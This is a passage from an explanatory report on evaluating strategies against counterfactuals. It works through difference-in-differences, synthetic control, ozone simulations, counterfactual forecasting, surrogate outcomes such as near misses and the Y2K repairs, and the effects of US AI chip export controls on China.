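
Comparing only the levels after the rise would be misleading, because Pennsylvania's restaurants were larger to begin with. Comparing New Jersey only with its own past would miss whatever made Pennsylvania's restaurants shrink. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

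0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 extra workers per restaurant

This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the higher wage, New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost 2.16 workers each. The two groups can differ in size, as long as their employment would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can verify this for the period after the rise, but researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable.

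Card and Krueger had only one survey from before the rise, so they could not compare earlier trends within their own data. They could, however, check their comparison against New Jersey restaurants that already paid at least $5 an hour, which the law barely affected. Employment at these restaurants fell by about as much as it did in Pennsylvania, which suggests that the same forces affected both states. Even with a good comparison group, errors in measurement can distort an estimate. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records instead of the telephone survey and concluded that the higher wage had reduced employment.

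### A synthetic West Germany

Sometimes no single neighbour makes a good comparison. When West Germany united with the much poorer East in 1990, no other rich country was similar enough to show how West Germans would have fared without reunification. In *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (2015), Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller therefore combined several countries into one comparison.

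They began with 16 other members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, leaving out those that had suffered large shocks of their own, such as Finland and Sweden. They then used a computer to find the mix of the 16 that best resembled West Germany before 1990 in income per person, inflation, trade, industry, schooling and investment. No country could have a negative weight, and the weights had to add up to 100%. These limits keep the mix within the range of the real countries and avoid the extrapolation that King and Zeng warned about.

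The result was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. The other 11 countries received practically no weight. For each year after 1990, the estimated effect of reunification is West Germany's actual income per person minus the weighted average of these five:

Effect = West Germany − (0.42 × Austria + 0.22 × United States + 0.16 × Japan + 0.11 × Switzerland + 0.09 × Netherlands)

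Real and synthetic West Germany had almost the same income for the three decades before 1990. Their incomes stayed close for about two more years, and then the real country fell behind. Between 1990 and 2003, reunification reduced West German income by an estimated $1,600 per person per year on average, or about 8% of its 1990 level. By 2003, the synthetic country's income was about 12% higher than the real one's.

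A gap like this could appear by chance, so the three researchers ran placebo tests, which apply the method where there should be no effect. In one test, they pretended that reunification had happened in 1975. If the method tended to produce false gaps, the real and synthetic countries should have separated after that date, but they did not.

They then pretended that each of the 16 other countries had reunified in 1990, and built a synthetic version of each. A large gap after 1990 means little if the synthetic country was already a poor match before then, so they divided each country's typical gap after 1990 by its typical gap before. West Germany had the highest ratio of all 17. A country picked at random would have had a one in 17 chance, or about 6%, of having the highest ratio.

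This test is weaker with fewer comparison countries. With only five, the affected country would have the largest ratio one time in six even if the event had no effect.

The researchers also dropped each of the five weighted countries in turn and still found a substantial loss, so the result did not depend on Austria or Japan alone. But the method attributes the whole difference after 1990 to reunification, so the $1,600 would include the effect of any other event that hurt West Germany but not the five. The estimate also covers only West German income, so it leaves out what East Germans gained and isn't the net effect of reunification.

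### When the strategy affects every case

Both statistical methods need comparison cases that the strategy did not affect. Austria trades heavily with Germany, so reunification may have changed Austrian incomes too. If it reduced them, the income estimated for synthetic West Germany was too low, and the true loss was larger than the estimate.

Difference-in-differences can be far off when the policy also affects the comparison group. Suppose a policy helps one company gain 5 points of market share, all from its only rival. The method subtracts the rival's loss of 5 from the company's gain of 5 and gives an effect of 10, twice the true figure. If a policy raises every company's costs by 5%, the estimated effect is zero because the changes cancel out.

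A global strategy may leave no unaffected case for comparison. A treaty on the atmosphere changes the air above countries that never signed it. American controls on AI chips can affect buyers and sellers far beyond China, which complicates [estimates of what the chip trade would have been without them](#). Collecting more data won't help, since all of it comes after the policy. The evaluator has to find out what produces the outcome and use that to calculate what would have happened without the policy.

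### The ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol

Atmospheric scientists have estimated what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that led countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

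Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a "world avoided" in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* Their computer model combined ozone chemistry with the movement and temperature of the air. They assumed that ozone-depleting substances would have kept increasing by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the world's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone over the poles becomes thin all year instead of only in certain seasons. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

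In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues simulated recent years using the weather that actually occurred, but with the extra chlorine that would have been in the atmosphere without the treaty. They estimated that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep hole there too.

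These results are more trustworthy than most counterfactuals because scientists can check the parts separately. Chemists measure in a laboratory how fast chlorine destroys ozone. Scientists can also run the model with actual emissions and compare the result with measured ozone. A model that reproduces the real atmosphere could still be wrong about one with far more chlorine, but the same chemical laws apply in both.

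Politics has no equivalent of these reaction rates. A government responds to what it expects others to do, and it may change its aims halfway through. Researchers still build political simulations. The replication materials for *The simulation manifesto* describe projects that simulated many possible pasts and futures so that researchers could treat real history as one sample from a wide range. Such a model can show what follows from a theory of politics, but its rules come from that theory, and nobody can measure them in a laboratory.

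The ozone studies also rely on a political assumption, that emissions would have grown by 3% a year. Between 1987 and 2065, growth at that rate multiplies annual emissions by ten, while growth of 1% a year slightly more than doubles them. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and other governments might also have acted on their own. The simulations are therefore strong evidence of what uncontrolled CFCs would have done to the ozone layer, but weaker evidence of what the treaty changed, because that depends on what governments would have done without it.

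### Forecasts for both choices

People can also estimate both outcomes before the decision, which avoids hindsight bias. A town could ask forecasters for the chance of a flood if it builds a levee and the chance if it does not. The difference is the effect the forecasters expect.

Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance of a flood if a town builds a levee. Without the levee, one puts the chance at 60% and the other at 12%, so the first thinks the levee would cut the risk by 50 percentage points and the second by only two. The town builds the levee and stays dry. Forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 for a flood, 0 for none). Both forecasters score 0.1², or 0.01, for their forecasts with the levee. Their forecasts without it can never be scored, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

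If the town makes many such decisions, it can learn which forecasters predict well for the options it chooses. It then has to assume that they are equally good at judging the options it rejects, which may be stranger and harder to predict.

The wording of the question can also mislead. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes the probability of an outcome given that something happens from its probability if someone makes that thing happen. The towns that expect the worst floods may be the ones that build levees, so a forecaster who thinks levees prevent floods could still reasonably give a higher chance of flooding "if the council builds" than "if it does not". The town can reduce this confounding by asking her to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the council builds.

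*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to score forecasts on questions that may never be resolved. Skilled forecasters would be randomly assigned to separate teams, and each team would predict the other team's median answer. The forecasters would learn within days how close they were. With the right rules, each team should do best by working out the most sensible answer, since the other team will be doing the same. But the score measures agreement, so two teams that make the same mistake would both score well.

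### Scoring counterfactuals in simulated worlds

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, looked for a setting where it could observe the outcome of the rejected choice. Its *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) announced a programme to test methods of counterfactual reasoning. After a failure, analysts often conclude that they would have avoided it by checking their assumptions or considering more explanations. Such lessons can become standard practice, although hardly anyone had measured how often they were right.

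According to Karger and colleagues, FOCUS ran from 2018 to 2021 and cost tens of millions of dollars. The programme used computer simulations because people can replay them with one event changed. Tetlock, whose team took part, says in the *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that one simulation was the strategy game Civilization V. Players might have to judge whether the Incas and the Swedes would have gone to war under different circumstances. Like real history, the game has many interacting parts, chance, and early events that shape later ones.

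*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville et al., 2021) describes an IARPA-funded competition of this type. Participants worked in teams of three, each on one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. They spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about three altered histories. They first studied the background and similar past cases. Each participant then drew up a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast, which they could revise after discussing it with their team.

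The researchers compared ways of combining the team's answers. Including each member's earlier forecast along with the final one worked best, but it improved the team's score by only 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about the actual outcomes worsened the score by 0.0019. A difference that small may well be chance, but if it held up in larger studies, it would be a reason not to choose counterfactual forecasters by their accuracy about actual outcomes. These comparisons also can't show whether the structured method beats unaided judgement.

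IARPA's *Intelligence Value* states that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly and that hundreds of people made predictions in the simulations, but it gives no figures for how much accuracy improved. The published evidence for the programme's success is therefore thin.

A related American defence programme, Ground Truth, tested researchers' methods instead of analysts' judgement. It created four simulated societies and hid their causal rules from the teams that studied them (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022, *Does big data serve policy?*). This design made it possible to check the teams' conclusions about causes as well as their predictions (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022).

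Lee and colleagues have since applied the idea to AI models, using Freeciv, a free game in the style of Civilization. The models read a report on a game at turn 60 and predict its later state. To create a counterfactual, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy continue. In two pilots, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. They describe these pilots as demonstrations, too small to fully test causal forecasting.

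Even here, one run of each version is not enough to measure an effect, because the game involves chance and the two runs might have ended differently from each other without the extra gold. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same starting position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often each outcome occurs. With enough runs of both versions, an evaluator could compare their average results, much as in a randomised trial.

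The largest remaining doubt is whether skill in a game carries over to real decisions. Tetlock calls this a "leap of faith", and Karger and colleagues note that a century of research has shown that training in one subject is hard to transfer to another. Opponents in Freeciv also follow fixed rules, whereas a real government can notice an embargo and change its plans.

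## How can a strategy be judged before its final outcome is known?

An evaluator needs an outcome to compare with what would have happened otherwise. For many strategies, that outcome is decades away or is a disaster that may never come. A campaign for a pandemic treaty, for example, tries to prevent something that might happen once a century. Its donors have to decide next year whether to keep funding it, so they look at what they can measure by then, such as how many countries have signed. The number of signatures is a surrogate outcome, an early, measurable result that people use in place of the final outcome they care about.

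Medical researchers have long used surrogates, early measurements that stand in for the final outcome. A trial may take ten years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, but only a few weeks to show whether it lowers their blood pressure.

### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate, which *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) summarises as two conditions. The treatment and the surrogate must be correlated, so patients who take the drug should tend to have lower blood pressure. And for patients with the same blood pressure, whether they took the drug should make no further difference to their chance of survival. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives this second condition in symbols:

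T ⊥ Y | S

T is the treatment, Y is the final outcome, and S is the surrogate. The line means that T and Y are independent once S is known.

Here are invented results for 100 patients without a drug, 100 on drug A and 100 on drug B.

| | No drug | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with normal blood pressure | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Deaths among them | 2 (5%) | 4 (5%) | 12 (15%) |
| Patients with high blood pressure | 60 | 20 | 20 |
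| Deaths among them | 12 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 6 (30%) |
| All deaths | 14 | 8 | 18 |

Drug A meets both conditions. It doubles the number of patients with normal blood pressure, and the death rate at each level of blood pressure is the same as without the drug. Drug B improves blood pressure just as much, and patients with normal blood pressure still die half as often as the others. Yet deaths rise from 14 to 18, because drug B also harms patients in another way, perhaps by damaging the liver.

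*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better final outcome, but the treatment makes the final outcome worse.

A surrogate can still be useful when a treatment has side effects. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers cancer treatments whose toxicity can kill patients. If that risk is unrelated to the surrogate, larger improvements in the surrogate can still predict longer survival. But if the risk grows with the benefit, improving the surrogate may not lengthen patients' lives.

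*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a treatment that works only through the surrogate can produce the paradox. Suppose that lower blood pressure would lengthen the lives of 70 patients out of 100 and shorten the lives of the other 30. A drug that lowered blood pressure in only 10 of the 70 but in all of the 30 would shorten more lives than it lengthened.

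To check Prentice's main condition, a researcher fits one statistical model that predicts the final outcome from the treatment, and another that also includes the surrogate. If the treatment's estimated effect disappears in the larger model, the surrogate seems to account for the whole effect. But the check requires final outcomes for many treated and untreated people, which nobody has for a strategy that is the first of its kind. The condition also describes a whole population, so a surrogate can meet it and still mislead in an individual case.

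### The heart-rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first found patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

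After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). The researchers had already stopped this part of the trial because of the deaths. The drugs increased deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which they were supposed to prevent, with 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

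A doctor who checked only for extra heartbeats would have thought the treatment was working. CAST exposed the mistake because it had nearly 1,500 patients, a control group and a final outcome that arrived within months. An evaluator of a one-off strategy usually has none of these.

### Disasters that do not happen

When disasters are rare, most years are quiet with or without the strategy, so waiting to see whether one occurs, instead of using surrogates, usually provides little early evidence of whether the strategy works.

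Suppose a strategy either halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% or does nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4% if the strategy works (0.99¹⁰) and 81.7% if it does not (0.98¹⁰). That outcome is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the strategy works. An evaluator who started out 50% confident that it works would now be 52.5% confident.

To become 95% confident that the strategy works, she needs a ratio of 19, which takes about 290 years without a catastrophe. Even if the strategy works, there is only about a 5% chance of going that long without one. A catastrophe in any given year is half as likely if the strategy works, so seeing one would lower her confidence only from 50% to 33%.

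| Yearly risk without the strategy | Yearly risk with it | Likelihood ratio after ten quiet years | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 | 25 |
| 2% | 0% | 1.2 | 146 |
| 2% | 1% | 1.1 | 290 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.01 | 2,940 |

In practice, nobody knows what the risk would have been without the strategy, and there may never have been any danger. Ten quiet years favour that explanation over one in which the strategy halved the risk from 2%, also by a ratio of about 1.1.

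Many people credit nuclear deterrence or international institutions with preventing another war on the scale of the Second World War. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests whether the decades since that war were unusual, using a model in which the risk of large wars never changes. Five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. Yet most of the histories simulated with the model contained a peace at least as long and as quiet. The model gives a 43% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years. The risk may still have fallen, but the long peace is weak evidence that it did.

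### What near misses add

Near misses are more common than disasters, so an evaluator has more of them to count. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* defines a near miss as an event in which a potentially harmful process began but was intercepted before it permanently injured the patient.

In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) suggests that without such people there might already have been a global nuclear war. The two incidents show that the danger was real, since events had gone far enough to depend on one person's judgement, but also that a safeguard held both times.

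If ten near misses occurred in 50 years and none became a disaster, the chance of disaster in each was probably below 50%, because at 50% the chance of escaping all ten would be about one in 1,000. The chance of escaping all ten is 35% if each near miss had a 10% chance of becoming a disaster, and 90% if each had a 1% chance. The record is therefore only 2.6 times as likely at 1% as at 10%. With a near miss every five years, those two figures correspond to yearly disaster risks of 0.2% and 2%.

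Finding out what kept each near miss from becoming a disaster helps in judging a strategy. An alarm built for the purpose would probably work again, but a sceptical officer may not be on duty next time. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers fail to learn from lucky escapes because they count them as successes and feel safer. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people underestimated a hazard and took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can make them more careful.

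Near misses can also serve as a surrogate. Suppose they occur in 40% of years without a strategy and 20% of years with one that works. If two of the next ten years have a near miss, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 in favour of the strategy working, which is much stronger evidence than the ratio of 1.1 from ten years without a catastrophe. But the count also falls if staff stop reporting incidents, and rises if a new monitoring system detects more of them. A strategy might also prevent many small failures while making a rare, large one more likely.

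### Did the year-2000 repairs work?

For decades, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. By the late 1990s, people feared that power grids, banks and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent an estimated $500 billion on preparations, including $100 billion in the United States. Only minor disruptions occurred.

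Two months later, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had overseen the preparations, concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the spending had been necessary. The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. He thinks organisations should have waited and fixed whatever failed, except for critical systems that had to run without interruption.

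Engineers could observe the counterfactual for a single machine by setting its clock forward. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives several examples. When the carmaker Chrysler tried this at a factory in 1997, the security system let nobody in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. These tests are good evidence that some unrepaired systems would have failed, but they don't show how much damage the failures would have done before someone fixed them. Some systems did fail in January 2000. Thomas's list includes 15 reactor shutdowns and a video shop that charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years.

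Quiggin's main evidence is that countries that did much less to prepare also had few problems. Italy's official year-2000 body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Defenders of the spending replied that such countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied more on old software.

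A better reply is that Italy also benefited from work done elsewhere. When the Italian coordinator began checking with important utilities, they told him the problem was already fixed. Multinational companies had apparently been working with them without telling the government (Umpleby, 2001, *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*). Software companies also distributed their corrections worldwide, according to The Conversation. Late starters paid less, too. According to Thomas, experts had expected repairs to cost over $4 per line of code by 1998, but automated tools reduced this to a few cents. Italy was therefore a poor comparison case because work done elsewhere affected it. Austria may have been a poor comparison case after German reunification for the same reason.

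Quiggin asks why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, should not have copied Italy. The question is fair, but Italy's experience only suggests what happens when one country does little while others do a lot. It doesn't show what would have happened if every country had waited, so the worldwide effort may have prevented serious damage even if Australia spent far too much.

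The predictions favour Quiggin. He wrote in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated, while a British organisation advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Experts had also expected 2–3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail, but the senators' report says that later tests put the figure at 0.001%. However, the explanation about multinationals also had support before the new year. Umpleby reports that American officials had learned by November 1999 that the companies had been working with foreign utilities, which were in good shape.

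The evidence best supports the view that Y2K repairs to critical systems prevented real failures, but much of the other work was unnecessary. Nobody knows how much of the $500 billion went to each. Quiggin found no serious attempt to compare the costs and benefits afterwards. He also notes that officials had little reason to recommend waiting, because they would have been blamed for any failure, while those who recommended repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin says in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

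### Why the date of the verdict matters

Many programmers avoided the year-2000 problem by keeping two-digit years and changing how the software interpreted them. In Thomas's example, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This repair worked on 1 January 2000, but it would fail in 2020 if the program was still in use.

The verdict on a strategy can change more than once. Suppose a town spends 10 million on a levee that prevents 1 million in damage each year. After five years, the town is 5 million worse off than it would have been without the levee. After 20 years, it is 10 million better off. Meanwhile, people have built houses on the low ground because it seems safe. In year 25, a huge flood pours over the levee and does 30 million in damage. Without the levee, the houses would not have been there and the damage would have been 12 million. By then the levee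 has saved the town 15 million more than it cost, but it adds 18 million to the flood damage, which leaves the town 3 million worse off than if it had never built the levee.

The date of evaluation matters especially for strategies that only delay something. Suppose an embargo delays a country's new weapon from 2030 to 2034. In 2029, the embargo seems to have achieved nothing, because the country would not have had the weapon yet anyway. In 2032, it seems to have kept the country from getting the weapon. By 2035, the country has the weapon, and the embargo has only delayed it by four years. Whether that delay justified the embargo depends on what people did with those years.

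Waiting longer shows more of a strategy's effects, but it also makes the counterfactual harder to estimate because more unrelated events intervene. In the study of German reunification, the estimate for 2003 is reliable only if nothing else affected West Germany differently from its comparison countries for 13 years. An evaluator should therefore give a date as well as a baseline. For example, someone can check the claim that "the levee had saved money by year 20, compared with doing nothing," and that claim can remain true after a flood in year 25.

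### Surrogates for AI strategies

People who try to reduce the dangers of advanced AI mostly care about future outcomes, such as whether AI causes a catastrophe. They have no earlier cases with known final outcomes on which to test a surrogate. The table shows four common surrogates and what must be true for each to predict a better final outcome.

| Surrogate | Assumed link to the final outcome | How the link could fail |
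|---|---|---|
| AI companies publish safety policies | Companies follow the policies even when this is costly, and the measures reduce the danger | Companies weaken the policies under competitive pressure, or the policies reassure governments that would otherwise have acted |
| Governments pass AI laws | Governments enforce the laws, and companies become safer as a result | The laws miss the main dangers, or a weak law takes the place of a stronger one |
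| The United States has more computing power than China | Less computing power holds back Chinese AI, and a larger American lead makes a good outcome more likely | Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently, or the United States uses its lead to go faster instead of taking more care |
| Dangerous AI systems arrive later | People use the extra time to make AI safer | They use the time for other things, or developers catch up quickly once the delay ends |

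A strategy can also affect the final outcome in ways that its surrogate does not measure, as drug B did. For example, a safety-focused laboratory might publish a careful policy and also push its rivals to build powerful systems sooner. Someone who counted only published policies would miss the effect on rivals.

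## Have chip export controls slowed Chinese AI, and has that improved AI outcomes?

The case for American export controls on AI chips rests on four claims: the controls keep advanced chips out of China, so Chinese developers have less computing power, so their models fall behind American ones, and AI turns out better for the world as a result. The controls could succeed at any of the first three steps and still fail at the next. They have probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers. The size of the resulting setback to Chinese models is much less certain, and nobody has measured whether the controls have made AI safer.

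### What the United States restricted, and when

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, and the most sought-after come from the American company Nvidia. In August 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. It introduced much broader controls that October and has changed them repeatedly since. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares these controls with those of the Cold War, describes most of the changes up to August 2025.

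| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need licences for a wider range of advanced chips and for the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | The government tightens the limits on chip performance and requires licences for 43 more countries |
| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment |
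| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that it had designed for China to stay within the limits |
| August 2025 | The government allows H20 sales again, reportedly because China relaxed its own controls on critical minerals |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need licensed chips |

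Before the last of these changes, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a country such as Malaysia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give Chinese-owned companies computing power above a set threshold. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at about 760 H100s, a very small cluster, and notes that data centres inside the United States are so far exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters need licences to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear buyers will pass chips on to China.

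The controls changed too many times to count as a single treatment like a drug in a trial. The government could have made or skipped each of the seven changes in the table, which gives up to 128 possible policies. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the rules, and Chinese companies bought early when they expected new rules. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, partly at Washington's urging, so an evaluator has to decide whether those count as part of the American strategy. Published rules can also differ from enforced ones. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

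Counting approved licences would also overstate how many H200 chips Chinese developers have. The United States has approved the H200 for sale to China, but Beijing has in effect blocked imports to make companies buy Chinese chips, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, so trade figures that treat Hong Kong as part of China would overstate the number too.

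Washington stopped Chinese companies from getting H200s for their data centres outside China. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of the chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the Commerce Department returned every application without acting on it. This refusal probably made a large difference, whereas an American ban on H200s for mainland China would have made little difference while Beijing was turning them away.

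### Did fewer chips reach China?

The most careful estimate of the effect on trade comes from *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), by economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The paper uses monthly figures for exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies from January 2017 to August 2024. The figures cover 32 product codes for chips, the wafers they are made from and chipmaking equipment.

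Their method extends difference-in-differences, which compares changes in affected and unaffected groups. They measured how exports of restricted products to China changed relative to exports of the same products to other countries and of unrestricted products to China.

| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21.6% |
| Equipment from the United States | No clear effect |
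| Chips from the other exporters | No clear effect overall |
| Equipment from the other exporters | +66.2% |

The estimate for American chips is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 39% to almost no change. A second model, which excludes months without trade, gives a more precise estimate of a larger fall, 36%.

The product codes also combine AI chips with many other kinds, so exports of AI chips could have fallen by much more or much less than the 21.6% fall for all restricted chips. Nvidia's chips may not appear in American export figures, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The estimated 25.8% fall in Taiwan's chip exports to China may be a better guide to AI chips, though it also covers all kinds of chips.

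Diverted trade could exaggerate the effect. If exporters sell chips to Malaysia instead of China, sales to China fall and sales to a comparison country rise, even though the Malaysian buyers may send the same chips on to China. Bonnet and colleagues tested for re-routing and report that their main results held up, but customs records do not capture smuggled chips.

The rise in equipment exports came mainly from the EU (139%), Singapore (94%) and Japan (65%). Chinese chipmakers were replacing American suppliers, but they also reportedly hurried to buy machines before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect. Those early purchases may mean fewer purchases later, and the data stop in August 2024. Chinese industrial policy could also have raised demand for these machines at the same time. Allowing for changes in demand across broader groups of products reduced the estimated rise from 66% to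 about 37%. Even the smaller figure suggests that the controls did not cut China off from the equipment it needs to make its own chips.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Mint cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, studied traces in the models themselves. His analysis suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they could have accessed only by renting or smuggling them.

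### How much computing power does China have?

Rented chips never enter China, so import counts don't include them. ChinaTalk estimates that they provided about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, but it has since built a new model, so the lower figure doesn't show that renting declined. The Institute for Progress puts the share at nearly a quarter.

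If that last figure and the think tank's estimate for smuggling are both right, China gets up to 45% of its computing power through leaks and loopholes in the controls. Assuming China would not have replaced that computing power from other sources, they have increased its supply by up to about four-fifths (45% divided by the remaining 55%).

Smuggling and renting chips abroad are also evidence that the controls have an effect, since companies would rarely do either if they could buy the same chips openly at home. Rented chips are especially important for the largest models, which need thousands of chips working together. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power China can use for such models, the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. The American company Anthropic used roughly that much in total at the end of 2025.

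None of these figures shows how much computing power China would have had without any controls. The United States might be well ahead anyway, because its companies have been building data centres on an enormous scale. The gap between the two countries therefore does not measure the effect of the controls.

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* used scenarios to compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies under two policies. Under the first, the United States makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers. Under the second, it enforces strict limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales. In these scenarios, the American total in 2027 is six times the Chinese total under the first policy and 12 times under the second. By 2030, the ratio also depends on how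 many chips China can make itself.

| US policy | American advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | American advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

These are scenarios, and Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely. But they show why the eventual gap will be hard to interpret, because a fivefold advantage in 2030 could result from either lenient controls and slow Chinese production or strict controls and fast Chinese production.

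The table also shows that the benefit of strict enforcement depends on whether it speeds up China's move to self-reliance. If Chinese chip production would grow slowly under either policy, strict enforcement raises the American advantage in 2030 from five times to 17 times. If strict enforcement caused production to grow quickly instead, the advantage would be five times under either policy.

ChinaTalk estimated how long the November 2026 rule alone would delay China in reaching a given level of computing power. By the end of 2028, every 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops would add a little over a month. At that rate, stopping half of it would delay China by about six months, and stopping a fifth by a little over two. The delay depends heavily on enforcement. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose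 videos for a user, and a company could try to claim that exemption for other work.

### Have Chinese models fallen behind?

Mint reports that Chinese models have for some time been around six months behind American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could be up to nine months. Both estimates are much shorter than one might expect from such a large gap in computing power. Chinese developers can learn from published American work, and some have used distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

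A six-month lag doesn't mean that the controls caused a six-month delay. They account for the whole lag if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up, and for none of it if those developers would have been six months behind anyway. Chip scarcity may also have pushed developers to find efficient methods they would otherwise have missed, so the controls could even have shortened the lag.

A constant lag can also hide a growing difference in ability. Suppose American models improve by 10 points a year on some test, and Chinese models reach the same scores six months later. The difference is five points. If American progress doubles to 20 points a year and the lag stays at six months, the difference grows to 10 points.

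The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export rules. The US government restricted the H800 in October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that the first limits were too loose, but weaker evidence about the later ones. Many people nonetheless took it as proof that the controls had failed when R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

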